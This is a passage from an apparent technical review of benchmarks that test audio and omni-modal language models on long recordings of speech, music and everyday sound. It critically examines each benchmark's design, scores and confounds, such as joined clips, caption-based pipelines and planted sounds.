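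Luo and colleagues' results don't fit well with their description of the early drop in scores as models getting lost in the middle. The last-word task has one of the steepest drops, even though its evidence is always at the end of the recording. Unlike Ahia and colleagues, they also don't report scores by where the evidence appears.

Some wrong answers can't be used to judge what the model heard. In one long recording, the last word was "King". Qwen2-Audio's recorded answers include a refusal, the word "nervous", and "speech" repeated over and over. All count as wrong, though only "nervous" is an attempt to answer the question. Similar failures may explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.3 for summaries of long recordings while the cheaper Flash-Lite scored 62.3.

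*LongSpeech* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) separates formatting failures from wrong answers in its counting tasks by reporting how many of a model's responses were usable and how many were right. The test has eight tasks and over 100,000 stretches of speech, each about ten minutes long. When Mistral's Voxtral had to count the speakers, 99.8% of its responses were usable but only 28.5% were right, so almost none of its errors came from formatting. When it had to count how many unrelated pieces made up a recording, 76% were usable and 25.7% were right. Among the usable responses, 33.9% were right, so better formatting would have gained it perhaps eight points.

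Voxtral also had trouble following the order of topics over ten minutes. On questions such as which topic came tenth, it was fully right 23.7% of the time and at least partly right 48.8% of the time. Audio Flamingo 3 was fully right 6.1% of the time. But all the recordings in LongSpeech are about the same length, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models would do better on one-minute recordings.

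The cleanest way to find a cause is to change one thing about the model and keep the recording the same. Chaichana and colleagues did this by compressing the position numbers of Qwen2-Audio's tokens, which showed that unfamiliar positions caused part of its drop in performance. Comparing GigaChat Audio with and without time markers works the same way. *ScaleLong*, a test for video models, has another useful design. Its questions cover moments, scenes and the whole story of the same video, so differences between timescales can't come from using different material.

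### Attention spread over more tokens

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble with long inputs. A model's attention weights add up to 1, so more tokens have to share the same total. Suppose one audio token matters and its attention score is 5 points higher than the score of every other token. With n tokens altogether, its share of the attention is

w = e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

At 25 tokens a second, one minute of sound gives 1,500 tokens and twenty minutes gives 30,000. If the one relevant token gets 9% of the attention in the one-minute recording, it gets only 0.5% in the twenty-minute recording with the same scores. The model could restore the 9% by raising that token's score by 3 points (ln 20), so the loss isn't inevitable. But training only on short clips doesn't require a model to make this adjustment.

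Luo and colleagues believe that such dilution causes the drop in scores. They drew heat maps of the attention in three open models, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MiniCPM-o 2.6. In the first part of a recording, the maps show a sharp diagonal line, which means tokens attend mainly to their neighbours. The line blurs in the middle part and is diffuse in the last.

The maps are weak evidence for that explanation because they don't compare recordings that a model got right with ones it got wrong. Some blurring is also bound to occur, since later tokens have more earlier ones to attend to. It needn't be harmful, because a model answering a question about the first minute has to attend to much earlier tokens, and this would appear far from the diagonal. For Qwen2-Audio at least, unfamiliar positions are also known to be part of the problem.

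The researchers then fine-tuned the same three models with other forms of attention. Sliding-window attention restricts each token to a fixed number of tokens just before it. Sparse attention adds selected tokens from elsewhere in the recording, which every token can attend to. They tested the results on the middle-length recordings only. Sparse attention usually worked better. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, with the share of the original loss that it recovered:

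| Task | Short, original model | Middle, original model | Middle, sparse attention | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about the content | 30.5 | 18.4 | 29.3 | 90% |
| Name the last word | 22.5 | 14.9 | 20.9 | 79% |
| Transcribe everything | 50.1 | 16.8 | 25.2 | 25% |
| Summarise | 31.1 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 8% |

Remedies recover nearly all of a model's ability on some tasks, so the paper's headline figure of 50% is not a general limit. That figure comes from the transcription results, where 25.2 is half of 50.1. The original model already scored a third of 50.1, so the remedies account for only part of the 50%.

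It isn't clear that sparse attention caused the gain either. The scores for ordinary attention come from the original models, which had no fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning alone may have produced much of the gain. MiniCPM-o's score for transcribing one speaker rose from 0 to 15.7 on middle-length recordings, three times the original model's score on short ones. Undoing the damage from length should at best bring a model back to its short-recording score. The fine-tuning also used sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, or five and a half minutes of sound at 25 tokens a second, so the two Qwen models may have trained on recordings with the end missing.

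### Joined clips and intact recordings

Many tests of long audio consist of short clips joined together. Their great advantage is that the right answers are known, because a researcher who joins 20 labelled clips knows exactly what each one contains and when it occurs.

Intact long recordings are usually hard to label accurately. In BLAB, two people counted the speakers in each recording and a third settled any differences, but 60% of the recordings still needed a range of accepted answers. To find the advertisements, GPT-4 marked likely passages in the transcripts, and a person then removed the false ones and added those it had missed. *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) describes the same difficulty with training data. A model trained only on short speech did much worse on long speech, but the available long recordings had no transcripts or very noisy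 ones, so the team made long recordings by joining short audiobook clips.

*VoiceGiraffe* (2026) criticises recordings made by joining clips because they lack the natural continuity of real recordings and the occasional links between distant moments. In a real kitchen recording, the pan at 1:30 is related to the alarm at 3:05. Each clip in a joined recording usually makes sense alone, so a model can answer a question by finding the right clip and ignoring the rest.

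The effect of joining clips depends on which clips are used. Yang and colleagues made some of their recordings by putting sentences from one audiobook chapter back in order, which comes close to the original reading. About a third of their material consists of separate sentences from many volunteers, which were grouped by similar meaning but never spoken as a single text.

AudioMarathon (He et al.) tests models on recordings of 90 to 300 seconds, made by joining clips. It has 6,567 questions in ten tasks and, unlike BLAB, covers music and everyday sound as well as speech. The best of 16 models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, averaged 70.5, compared with 87.6 for people. The paper reports that scores drop clearly as recordings get longer, but its results are averages over all lengths.

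AudioMarathon also has a task it calls multi-hop, meaning that the model must combine several pieces of evidence. A synthetic voice reads a passage from RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese schools, and the model answers a multiple-choice question about it. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 85.1 and people scored 88.1. This is weak evidence that the model connected distant moments in sound, because a transcript contains everything needed to answer the questions. The model may also have seen RACE in training, since it has been public since 2017. AudioMarathon compares the scores with random guessing, which gets 25, but not with a language model that sees only the questions.

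Removing audio tokens shows which of the ten tasks depend on more than a small part of the recording. The ranges below cover four ways of choosing the tokens to remove, all with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B:

| Task | All tokens | 60% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 94.7 | 39.2–82.2 | 0.0–62.9 |
| Exam passages | 82.3 | 63.8–75.3 | 54.1–58.2 |
| Sound events | 70.2 | 60.5–71.9 | 64.5–66.8 |
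| Music genre | 100.0 | 95.8–100.0 | 95.0–99.1 |

The model could still name the genre with a tenth of the tokens. A few seconds of a blues record are evidently enough to recognise it as blues, so the task doesn't test whether a model can follow five minutes of music. Performance fell more on the exam passages, which makes sense if the answers depend on particular sentences.

The method of choosing which tokens to remove mattered most for transcription. With 60% removed, keeping tokens at regular intervals preserved 82.2% of the words, removing tokens at random preserved 59.7%, and removing the tokens that got the least attention preserved 39.2%. Processing time fell by less than the token count did. With only 10% of the tokens left, processing still took 56% of the original time.

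A test can have exact answers and still use a mostly natural recording. A researcher could insert a sound, such as a smoke alarm, at a known time into an intact hour of kitchen noise. The rest of the recording would keep its continuity, though the alarm would have no connection to the events around it. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) uses intact recordings of minutes to hours in two languages. Intact recordings seem worth the effort, at least for training, because Chaubey and colleagues found that a model trained on joined clips reported more events that never happened.

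### Verses and choruses

BLAB, ChronosAudio and LongSpeech all test speech. Songs are a good test of a different ability, comparing distant moments, because their parts repeat minutes apart. A chorus is often recognisable only because the same words and melody come back, so a model that labels it correctly has probably compared those moments.

Jang, Ahia and colleagues (2026), in *BASS*, gave 14 models whole songs, about four minutes long on average. One task was to divide a pop song into sections such as verse and chorus, with a start and end time for each. The score is intersection over union, and an overlap counts only if the label is right. Another task was to find one kind of section, for instance all the choruses or just the second one. The scores are in per cent:

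| Model | Whole song | One kind of section |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.3 | 23.0 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 32.2 | 17.7 |
| Voxtral Small | 32.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 28.9 | 22.1 |
| Music Flamingo | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Even the best of these scores may not reflect much listening. If choruses take up a third of a song, a model that labelled the entire song "chorus" would get an overlap of about 33%. The first task also covers only 74 songs. Music Flamingo, a model built for music, did far worse than several general models, possibly because it had less training in writing lists of times.

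The models most often confused verses with choruses. Jang and colleagues point out that the sound of a single section can't reliably distinguish the two, and suspect that the models have had no training in musical structure over long stretches. Their explanation is plausible, and a model that judges each section separately would be likely to make this mistake.

The models were also better at locating early sections than late ones. This may be an effect of length, but it may also reflect the kind of section. An intro starts at 0:00 in every song, so a model can get its start right without listening. A bridge may come anywhere, and many songs have none. Comparing the first chorus with the third would be a fairer test of length, because the kind of section stays the same.

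In a third task, models had to say when a particular singer or rapper first appears, to within three seconds. Qwen3-Omni had the highest score, 9.4%. All the scores are multiples of 1/64, so it was probably right on 6 of 64 songs.

The longest recordings in the test average 14 minutes and consist of four songs separated by short silences. The model has to pick the song in which some quality, such as a high singing voice, is strongest. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32. It scored 65 when it had to pick the strongest of four qualities in a single song. The questions differ, so length explains at most part of the gap. Music Flamingo, which accepts 20 minutes of audio, scored 0.7, about the same as guessing.

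Models may also answer questions about familiar songs from memory. When Jang and colleagues gave three models only a song's artist and title, the models wrote out the lyrics more accurately than when they were given the audio. The experiment left out the questions about times, so it can't rule out that some models have also memorised where the chorus falls in a famous song.

Finding where a section of a song begins is easier than labelling it, since the drums may enter or the singing may stop at that point. *SongFormer* (2025), a paper on a specialised model for song structure, also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored 0.813 when a boundary could be up to three seconds off, slightly better than the specialised model, but only 0.423 when it had to be within half a second. A version of SongFormer trained on just 512 songs was better than Gemini at both precise boundaries and labels. This suggests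 that the recordings contain the information needed for both tasks, and that a model can learn to use it from a fairly small collection.

Repetition is still hard for specialised models. *Structural Context from Audio and Lyric Evidence for Music Structure Analysis* (2026) introduces SCALE, which uses repeated lyrics as evidence for a chorus. In one song, SCALE avoided a false chorus that SongFormer had marked about 12 seconds in, and found four section boundaries that SongFormer had missed. It still missed some boundaries between adjacent sections of the same kind, where one chorus runs straight into the next.

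### Long recordings of everyday sound

There is less direct evidence for everyday sound than for music. AudioMarathon includes recordings of places such as airports and parks, and people identified all of them while the best model scored 72.2. But a recording of an airport sounds like an airport throughout, so a model doesn't need to connect one part with another to identify it. It would need to do so if asked, for example, whether a fridge switched on more often at the end of an hour-long recording than at the beginning.

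Tian and colleagues' test comes closer, because it asks models to write timelines of all kinds of sound in intact films and television shows. The timelines were much less accurate for these recordings than for short clips. To write one, a model must keep track of sounds that continue from one piece of the recording to the next, but it doesn't have to work out how events far apart are related. The test also has too few long recordings to show whether the models lose track of speech, music or background noise first.

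## Combining several cues, within a scene and across an hour

One sound can change what another means. *From Sounds to Scenes* gives the example of someone saying "It's time to go", which means lessons are over if a school bell is ringing, but means people need to get out if a siren is wailing. A model that transcribes the sentence and names the siren still has to combine the two to work out what the speaker means, and in a long recording the two cues may be half an hour apart.

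### Speech, events and background in one scene

The scenes in this benchmark last less than 30 seconds and have one or two speakers. GPT-4o wrote a script for each scene, with times for the speech, single events such as breaking glass, and a continuous background such as traffic. The researchers synthesised the speech, took the other sounds from existing collections, and overlaid all the audio at the scripted times.

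Each question has four answer options and belongs to one of four kinds. Contextual questions ask whether the surroundings confirm or contradict what someone says. Entity questions ask which thing in the scene explains an observation. Role questions ask who the speakers are. Counterfactual questions ask how a conclusion would change if one of the sounds were different.

One role question concerns two people on a night hike. The right answer is that one friend is reassuring the other, but a model chose a parent calming a child because it had misidentified one of the voices as a child's.

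GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 69 to 75% on each kind of question. To find out which sounds the answers depend on, the researchers replaced parts of the scenes with noise and tested Qwen2.5-Omni again. The scores are in per cent:

| What the model could hear | Contextual | Entity | Role | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62.1 | 61.1 | 51.4 | 65.4 |
| Speech and events | 60.6 | 60.5 | 51.5 | 64.3 |
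| Speech and background | 59.0 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Speech only | 57.5 | 53.4 | 49.8 | 55.2 |
| Events and background | 26.1 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 20.8 |
| Noise only | 20.4 | 17.5 | 22.9 | 27.9 |

If a question depends on two cues, a model should score near chance with either cue alone and well with both. Most of these questions don't fit that pattern. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 54% with speech alone and 60% with the full scene. Counting only points above chance, its speech-only score was 83% of its full-scene score. Only the loss of speech caused a collapse, although the paper says that losing any single layer does. Removing the background lowered scores by less than two points on every kind of question.

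Without the events, the model scored 7 points lower on entity questions and nearly 9 points lower on counterfactual ones, so it was combining words with other sounds at least some of the time.

Stronger models may combine cues more. GPT-4o scored 41.8% on entity questions from a transcript alone, while GPT-4o Audio scored 71.0% from the recordings. On the other three kinds of question, the gap was 14 to 17 points. The two models differ in training, so the extra sounds may not account for the whole gap.

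The gap was smaller when the text model was given captions instead of a transcript. A version of Qwen3-Omni that only writes captions, paired with a text model of the same size, scored 5 to 9 points below Qwen3-Omni. The captions mentioned 62% of the scripted events, and Qwen3-Omni mentioned only 65% when asked to describe the scenes, so the few extra events can hardly explain the gap. Qwen3-Omni probably uses details in its answers that it leaves out of its descriptions, such as the echo of a large hall.

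### Two skills in one question

*A Benchmark for Audio Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Christop, Czyżnikiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduces Audio Reasoning Tasks (ART), a test designed to exclude any task that a language model could solve from the output of one specialised system, such as a speech recogniser. ART has 9,000 yes-or-no questions across nine tasks, with equal numbers of yes and no answers. A synthetic voice asks each question within the recording, which lasts about 12 seconds on average.

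The table compares Audio Flamingo 3, the best audio language model in the study, with a cascade in which the text model Qwen3 reads a transcript from Whisper. The scores for six of the tasks, in per cent, were:

| Example of what the model must decide | Transcript cascade | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a bell rings as often as a cat meows | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| Whether one recording is a faster version of another | 50.4 | 49.2 |
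| Whether the same person speaks in two recordings | 50.1 | 51.7 |
| Whether "green" answers the question that a man asked | 62.5 | 55.4 |
| Whether the animal making a sound is bigger than a horse | 65.4 | 70.0 |
| Whether a speaker is talking about the sound that follows | 65.3 | 56.6 |

Over all nine tasks in this test of audio reasoning, the best system was the cascade, whose language model received no sound. It scored 56.2%, and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 54.7%. People scored 92.9% on a sample of 216 questions. After correcting for guessing, the cascade's score falls to about 12% and the human score to about 86%.

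The cascade's better scores show that some questions can still be answered without listening to the audio. If "green" answers neither the man's question nor the woman's, the transcript alone is enough to answer no. The question about an animal bigger than a horse is also easy to guess, because few animals are, although Whisper may sometimes transcribe an animal's call as a word.

These results are weak evidence that models can't combine skills, because the models may lack the skills themselves. Suppose a model counts the bells correctly 70% of the time, counts the meows equally well, and guesses whenever either count is wrong. It would score about 75% on comparing them (0.49 + 0.51 / 2). Audio Flamingo 3's score of 51.6% suggests that it could barely count either sound, or didn't attempt the task. The error analysis supports this, since models often failed to notice that a recording contained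 speech or other sounds, or transcribed the question instead of answering it.

Christop and colleagues tested only open models, most of them now old. The low scores may say little about current Gemini or Qwen models.

### Questions about an hour of sound

*VoiceGiraffe* uses recordings that average 55 minutes, rather than clips lasting seconds. Its 123 intact recordings cover sports, e-sports, television drama, news and podcasts, in English and Chinese, and about a third are longer than an hour. It has 1,500 questions with four options each. Of these, 1,000 are single-hop, which need evidence from one place, and 500 are multi-hop, which need evidence from two to four places, often tens of minutes apart.

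Half of the multi-hop questions are about causes. For the kitchen recording, one might be what led someone to open the window. The other half are about tracking events, such as how many times the door closed or which of four events never happened. Unlike the exam passages in AudioMarathon, the recordings also contain natural sound effects and music.

Researchers at Alibaba built the test mostly with AI models. They cut each recording into clips of 30 to 40 seconds, and Qwen3-Omni described each clip. Qwen3.5-Omni then used those descriptions and the full recording to write an overall account. Gemini 3.0 used both to write the questions and answers. One model looked for questions that could be answered without the audio, another checked the answers against the sound, and eight people reviewed what remained.

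Only four of the models could take the full recordings. The table gives human scores, those of the two models with the highest and lowest results on full recordings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores when it worked from its own captions. All are in per cent:

| Type of question | People | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, full recording | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full recording | Gemini 3.1 Pro, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
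| When something happens | 63.9 | 92.0 | 32.8 | 79.6 |
| What someone says | 90.7 | 94.0 | 53.0 | 97.5 |
| Sounds and music | 79.6 | 64.0 | 33.5 | 57.0 |
| Voice and manner of speaking | 79.2 | 72.0 | 46.3 | 66.3 |
| Causes | 52.2 | 77.2 | 36.4 | 85.2 |
| Tracking events | 61.1 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| All questions | 70.5 | 76.0 | 40.5 | 75.1 |

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus was the only model to beat people when answering from the full recordings. Its lead came almost entirely from questions about time and questions about causes. People were far better at questions about sounds and music, on which no model scored above 64% in any set-up.

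The model's advantage on questions about time comes partly from the test format. The annotators listened to each recording once and then answered several questions, so they had to remember roughly when things happened. The model received the recording with each question. People who could rewind would surely do better than these annotators, although *VoiceGiraffe* calls the human score an upper bound.

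### Captions and a separate reasoner

Most models in the study can't take an hour of audio, so the researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows, and each of these models wrote a caption for every window. The captions cover the words spoken, the speakers' apparent age, sex, emotion and pitch, and any other sounds or music. An average recording produces about 110 captions.

The same model then answered the questions from its captions. In two further experiments, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro read the captions and answered instead. Overall scores, in per cent, were:

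| Model that wrote the captions | Same model answers | GPT-5.2 answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro answers | Full recording, no captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 3.7 | 62.9 | 76.5 | – |
| MiMo-Audio | 38.2 | 62.9 | 74.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.1 | 60.3 | 71.9 | – |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 51.4 | – |
| Qwen3-Omni | 50.6 | 57.9 | 76.4 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 | 61.3 | 76.2 | 46.6 |
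| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1 | 59.6 | 75.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 57.9 | 57.0 | 73.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 66.2 | 59.5 | 78.3 | 76.0 |

MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, scored 3.7% when it read its own captions. Guessing would get 25%, so it must have failed to give a usable answer most of the time. Yet its captions were as useful to Gemini 3.1 Pro as Gemini's own. Most of the difficulty for a model like this is in working through 110 captions rather than describing half a minute of sound.

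Scores depend heavily on which model reasons over the captions. Gemini scored above 70% with captions from several small models, while GPT-5.2 reached at most 62.9% with captions from any open model. Good reasoning also can't make up for poor captions. Gemini scored only 51.4% with captions from Audio Flamingo 3.

GPT-5.2 even lowered the scores of the two Gemini models. The paper attributes this to GPT-5.2 reasoning less well than the Gemini models over long inputs and says it may invent causal links. But the losses were concentrated in two types of question. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions, GPT-5.2 scored 96.5% on questions about what people said, only a point below Gemini. On questions about when things happened, it scored 32.8%, while Gemini scored 79.6% from the same text.

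GPT-5.2 scored 84.0% on the same questions with MiMo-Audio's captions, so it can evidently read times from captions. One possible cause of the problem is that some captions gave times from the start of each 30-second window, and GPT-5.2 read them as times from the start of the recording. If so, a clearer format would fix much of the problem.

Its other big loss was on questions about causes, where it scored 45.6% and Gemini scored 85.2%. Gemini 3.0 wrote the questions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may judge causes in a similar way. With MiniCPM-o's captions, there was a similar gap: Gemini beat GPT-5.2 by 29 points on multi-hop questions but by only 6 on single-hop ones. Better reasoning could also produce this pattern. Questions written by people, or by another company's model, would help separate the two explanations.

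Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 75.1% with captions to 40.5% with the full recording is the most surprising result in the table. *VoiceGiraffe* attributes it to an hour of context overwhelming the model, but that is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Gemini does much better with full recordings on LongAudioSpan, and in tests by Kutsakov and colleagues, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash usually located phrases in long meetings to within about a second. Yet in VoiceGiraffe, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered barely half of the questions about speech content correctly. A fault in how the audio reached the model, such as a shortened file, would explain these results at least as well as a limit on its ability to process audio.

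The Qwen models did better with full recordings than with their own captions, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus gained nearly 10 points. Most of its gain came from questions about time, where its score rose from 44.8% to 92.0%. It gained only 3.5 points on questions about sounds and music, so using captions instead of recordings doesn't explain why models do so much worse than people on those questions.

Scores also fell as recordings got longer, but not by much. From the shortest recordings to the longest, the closed models' average dropped from 66.0% to 60.5% with their own captions and from 61.7% to 55.1% with the full audio. The longer recordings also come with different questions.

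### Whether the problem is memory

Nearly all the models did better on causes than on tracking events, while people did better on tracking. *VoiceGiraffe* concludes that models can reason about prominent evidence but can't retain events scattered over an hour.

One problem with this conclusion is that most of the models worked from text captions, which remained available to them, so they did not have to retain an hour of sound. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which was tested with both kinds of input, scored 17.6 points lower on tracking than on causes with the full recording and 19.6 points lower with captions. If fading memory for sound caused this gap, captions should have narrowed it.

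Detection errors also lower accuracy more on tracking questions, because a model has to find every occurrence of an event to count it correctly, while a causal question may need only two facts. If a model detects each event 90% of the time, it finds both events in a causal link 81% of the time (0.9²), but all eight fouls in a match only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). This difference would appear even if the model's memory did not degrade over the recording.

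The causal questions may be easier to guess, too. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 64.4% on them from its own captions, well above the human score of 52.2%, while GPT-5.2 scored only 38.4% from the same captions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 13 points lower than Audio Flamingo 3 on multi-hop questions as a whole. Audio Flamingo 3 has only 8 billion parameters, so it probably chose the most plausible-sounding answer rather than finding causal evidence that both stronger models missed. The stronger models probably relied on captions that didn't contain the evidence.

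GPT-5.2's scores on the two types of question support this suspicion. Depending on which captions it read, it scored between 22.8% and 61.2% on tracking, but between 38.4% and 46.8% on causes. Better captions evidently helped it count events but hardly helped it identify causes. It scored higher on tracking than on causes with 10 of the 13 sets of captions, and the paper found that people also did better on tracking.

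People may not be better at tracking than at identifying causes, because the 9-point difference between their scores is within the margin of error. Eight people answering 150 questions each should have produced 1,200 answers, but the published percentages exactly fit a total of 373, of which 67 were about causes and 54 about tracking. With so few answers, the margin of error for the difference is about 18 points. Even with 1,200 answers, it would be about 10 points.

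People still probably don't share Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's large gap in the opposite direction, but memory may not be the reason. If the annotators knew the questions before they listened, they could have kept a tally of each event. If some of the causal answers reflect Gemini's interpretation, careful listeners would lose points for disagreeing with them, while models related to Gemini would gain points.

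The way the test was made also favours the winning model, because Qwen models described the recordings and any sound they missed was unlikely to become a question. Human reviewers could remove wrong answers, but that wouldn't add questions about the missed sounds. The result for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus is good evidence that a model can find a lot of information in an hour of audio, but much weaker evidence that this model listens better than people do.

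### The same question in a longer history

*VoxMem* (2026), from the University of Melbourne and the University of New South Wales, tests memory more directly. Its recordings are conversations between users and a voice assistant, spread over several sessions. Some sessions contain the evidence for an answer, others cover a similar topic with different details, and the rest are unrelated.

Each question appears with four lengths of history, from about 2.5 to 20 minutes. Each longer history adds more irrelevant sessions to the shorter one, but the question, answer and evidence stay the same.

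In one example, someone in a household asks what happened to the light fitting they had talked about replacing. Others in the family may have discussed it too, so the assistant has to recognise who is asking and find what that person said. A plain transcript doesn't identify the speaker.

NetEase's *对话 VoxMem 一作肖扬* (2026), an article based on an interview with the research team, reports results for 15 models on 799 questions. The questions cover four kinds of evidence: what someone said, who said it, how they said it and what else was audible. A model may have to retrieve a fact from one session, combine information from several sessions, follow a change over time or recognise that the evidence is missing.

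When models had to follow a change over time, accuracy was 44.5% for spoken content but 1.2% for background sounds. The task is the same in both cases, so models' ability to keep track of events depends on what they are hearing. One likely reason is that speakers often put a change into words, such as a new date for an appointment. When a background sound changes, such as a washing machine stopping, no one mentions it, so the model has to compare the sounds of two sessions.

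Models may score near zero because they forgot the sound or because they never detected it. The design can separate these explanations by comparing short and long histories. If a model can name the washing machine in a short history but not in a long one, detection alone doesn't explain the failure. If it fails in both, the error may not be due to the history's length.

The researchers also tested whether the questions need the audio by giving Gemini 3.7 Flash the shortest histories with everything the users said replaced by exact transcripts. Its score on questions about speakers, tone and background sounds fell from 46.2% to 4.4%, while its score on questions about spoken content fell only from 75.9% to 71.0%. This separates questions that need the audio from those that need only the words much more clearly than *From Sounds to Scenes* does, where speech alone was enough for most of the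 score.

Gemini 3.7 Flash got nearly half of the audio questions right in the short histories, so NetEase's description of the models as having "acoustic amnesia" is too strong for it. The researchers used synthetic voices, with one fixed voice per user, and mixed in background sounds at a set volume. Real voices vary with mood and distance from the microphone, which would probably make the task harder.

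### Long videos with sound

Two further tests use long videos, so they apply to omni-modal models, which take in pictures as well as sound. *TraceAV-Bench* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,200 questions about videos averaging 35 minutes, and 349 of the questions focus on audio. The team used AI models for most of the question writing. Each question comes with a chain of evidence, on average 3.7 pieces spread over 15 minutes.

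Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96.9% of the questions about speech correctly, 78.6% of those about background music and 63.6% of those about environmental sounds. There are only 88 questions about environmental sounds, but the gap between speech and the rest is too large to be due to chance. The speech questions also require several pieces of evidence, so the model can combine evidence from distant moments when that evidence is spoken.

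For open models, it is less clear that these questions test hearing. Qwen3-Omni scored 40.9% on environmental sounds with audio alone, the same as with silent video alone, and 59.1% with both. Random guessing would score about 19%. A picture of a beach may be enough to infer the sound of waves, even in a question meant to focus on audio.

Scores fell only slightly when questions had more pieces of evidence. On all the general questions, including visual ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.5% with two to four pieces and 66.7% with five or more. If each piece were a separate chance to fail, a score of 67.5% with three pieces would imply about 52% with five. Models can probably answer many of the questions with more evidence without using all of it, so the number of listed pieces overstates how much they have to combine.

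The position of the evidence mattered more. Every model did better when the first piece of evidence came in the first fifth of the video than when it came after the 40% mark. The average gap was 6.9 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 18.3. However, the early and late questions differ, so some of the gap may be because questions about openings are easier.

Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LVOmniBench*, had people write all 1,014 questions, about videos averaging 34 minutes. They tested models with silent video, with video and a transcript, and with video and its original sound. The scores, in per cent, were:

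| Model | Silent video | Video and transcript | Video and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 35.1 | 42.2 | 35.8 |
| Ming-Flash-Omni 2.0 | 33.6 | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 33.1 | 32.3 | 34.8 |

Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Flash-Omni, another open model, gained about 7 points from a transcript but almost nothing from the sound, which contains all the words in the transcript and more. Their language models could use the information once it was in writing, so the models must have failed to get much of it from half an hour of audio. Gemini 3 Flash gained more from the sound than from the transcript, even on questions about speech, where tone or the speaker's identity may have helped.

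Gemini's measured gain from sound may be somewhat too large. The researchers used a Gemini model to find questions that it could answer from pictures or sound alone, then rewrote or removed them. This would tend to lower Gemini's score on silent video. This filtering can't explain why the two Gemini scores with added information differ, or why the open models did better with a transcript than with sound.

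Tao and colleagues attribute the weakness mainly to the difficulty of processing long audio. They didn't run the same comparison on short extracts from these videos, which would show whether the open models can use the sound in shorter clips. They also sorted 153 of Gemini 3 Flash's errors by hand. About 20% came from mishearing, another 20% from looking in the wrong part of the video, and 24% from faulty reasoning about evidence the model had perceived correctly.

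## Whether hearing or reasoning fails first

When a model wrongly answers a question about an hour-long recording, it may have failed to find the relevant passage, misheard it, or drawn a bad conclusion from it. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published *LongAudioSpan*, a benchmark designed to test these steps separately. The team concludes that the hard part is picking a few relevant facts out of a long recording, which comes before reasoning.

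The benchmark has 360 recordings in English and Chinese, lasting from 10 minutes to 2.7 hours. Its 3,240 questions are divided into three levels. Perception questions cover what occurs, when, and how often. Understanding questions cover, for example, what a speaker means or where the topic changes. Reasoning questions cover causes, contradictions and links between distant passages. The team tested seven open and five closed models. The open models have input limits of 30 to 80 minutes of audio, so they received only the beginning of longer recordings.

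### Answers known in advance

Two-thirds of the questions are about what the recordings naturally contain. Of these, 1,080 have four answer options, and another 1,080 cover the same content without options. A language model wrote them from detailed captions, so they could not cover anything the captions left out, and an error in a caption could make the official answer wrong.

The remaining 1,080 questions avoid this problem because they are about changes the team made to the recordings. It inserted a synthetic sound, replaced a stretch with silence or unintelligible noise, or altered a stretch's volume or speed. Each recording has one kind of change, in one to three places, so the team knows the correct count and times exactly. The inserted sounds come from 62 categories, and the team excluded any category that might already occur in the recording.

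Each changed recording has a chain of three questions. In an example from *ReListen* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 41-minute recording has birdsong inserted at 9:36 and 30:09. The first question asks how many times birds sing and when they first do so. Its four options combine a count of one or two with a time near 9:39 or 30:12. The second asks what people are discussing when the birds first sing, and the third asks how that passage relates to other parts of the recording.

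Other tests with planted answers are simpler. *AVOC* (2026) inserts a spoken six-digit number into a video more than an hour long, at the same average volume as the rest of the sound. A model only has to find and repeat the number, whereas the chains also test whether it can use the surrounding passage.

Inserted sounds may be easier to find than natural ones. Hsu and colleagues had Qwen3-Omni check recordings in 20-second pieces. It placed the inserted sound it was asked to find within 30 seconds of the correct time in 62% of cases. With much the same procedure, it came that close for only 37% of questions about natural coughs in recorded meetings. Choosing a time at random would come that close for 4% of the cough questions.

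### The chain score

The chain score counts correct answers only up to the first error. If qⱼ is 1 when answer j is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

C = (q₁ + q₁q₂ + q₁q₂q₃) / 3

A model that gets only the first and third questions right scores 1/3. If it misses the first question, it scores zero whatever else it gets right. A model that guesses has a 1/4 chance of getting the first question right, 1/16 of getting the first two and 1/64 of getting all three, so its expected score is

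(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) / 3 = 10.9%

This rule is meant to deny credit for later answers that don't depend on finding the planted change. Such answers seem to be common. The five closed models answered the second question correctly 48.1% of the time after getting the first one right, and 44.9% of the time after getting it wrong.

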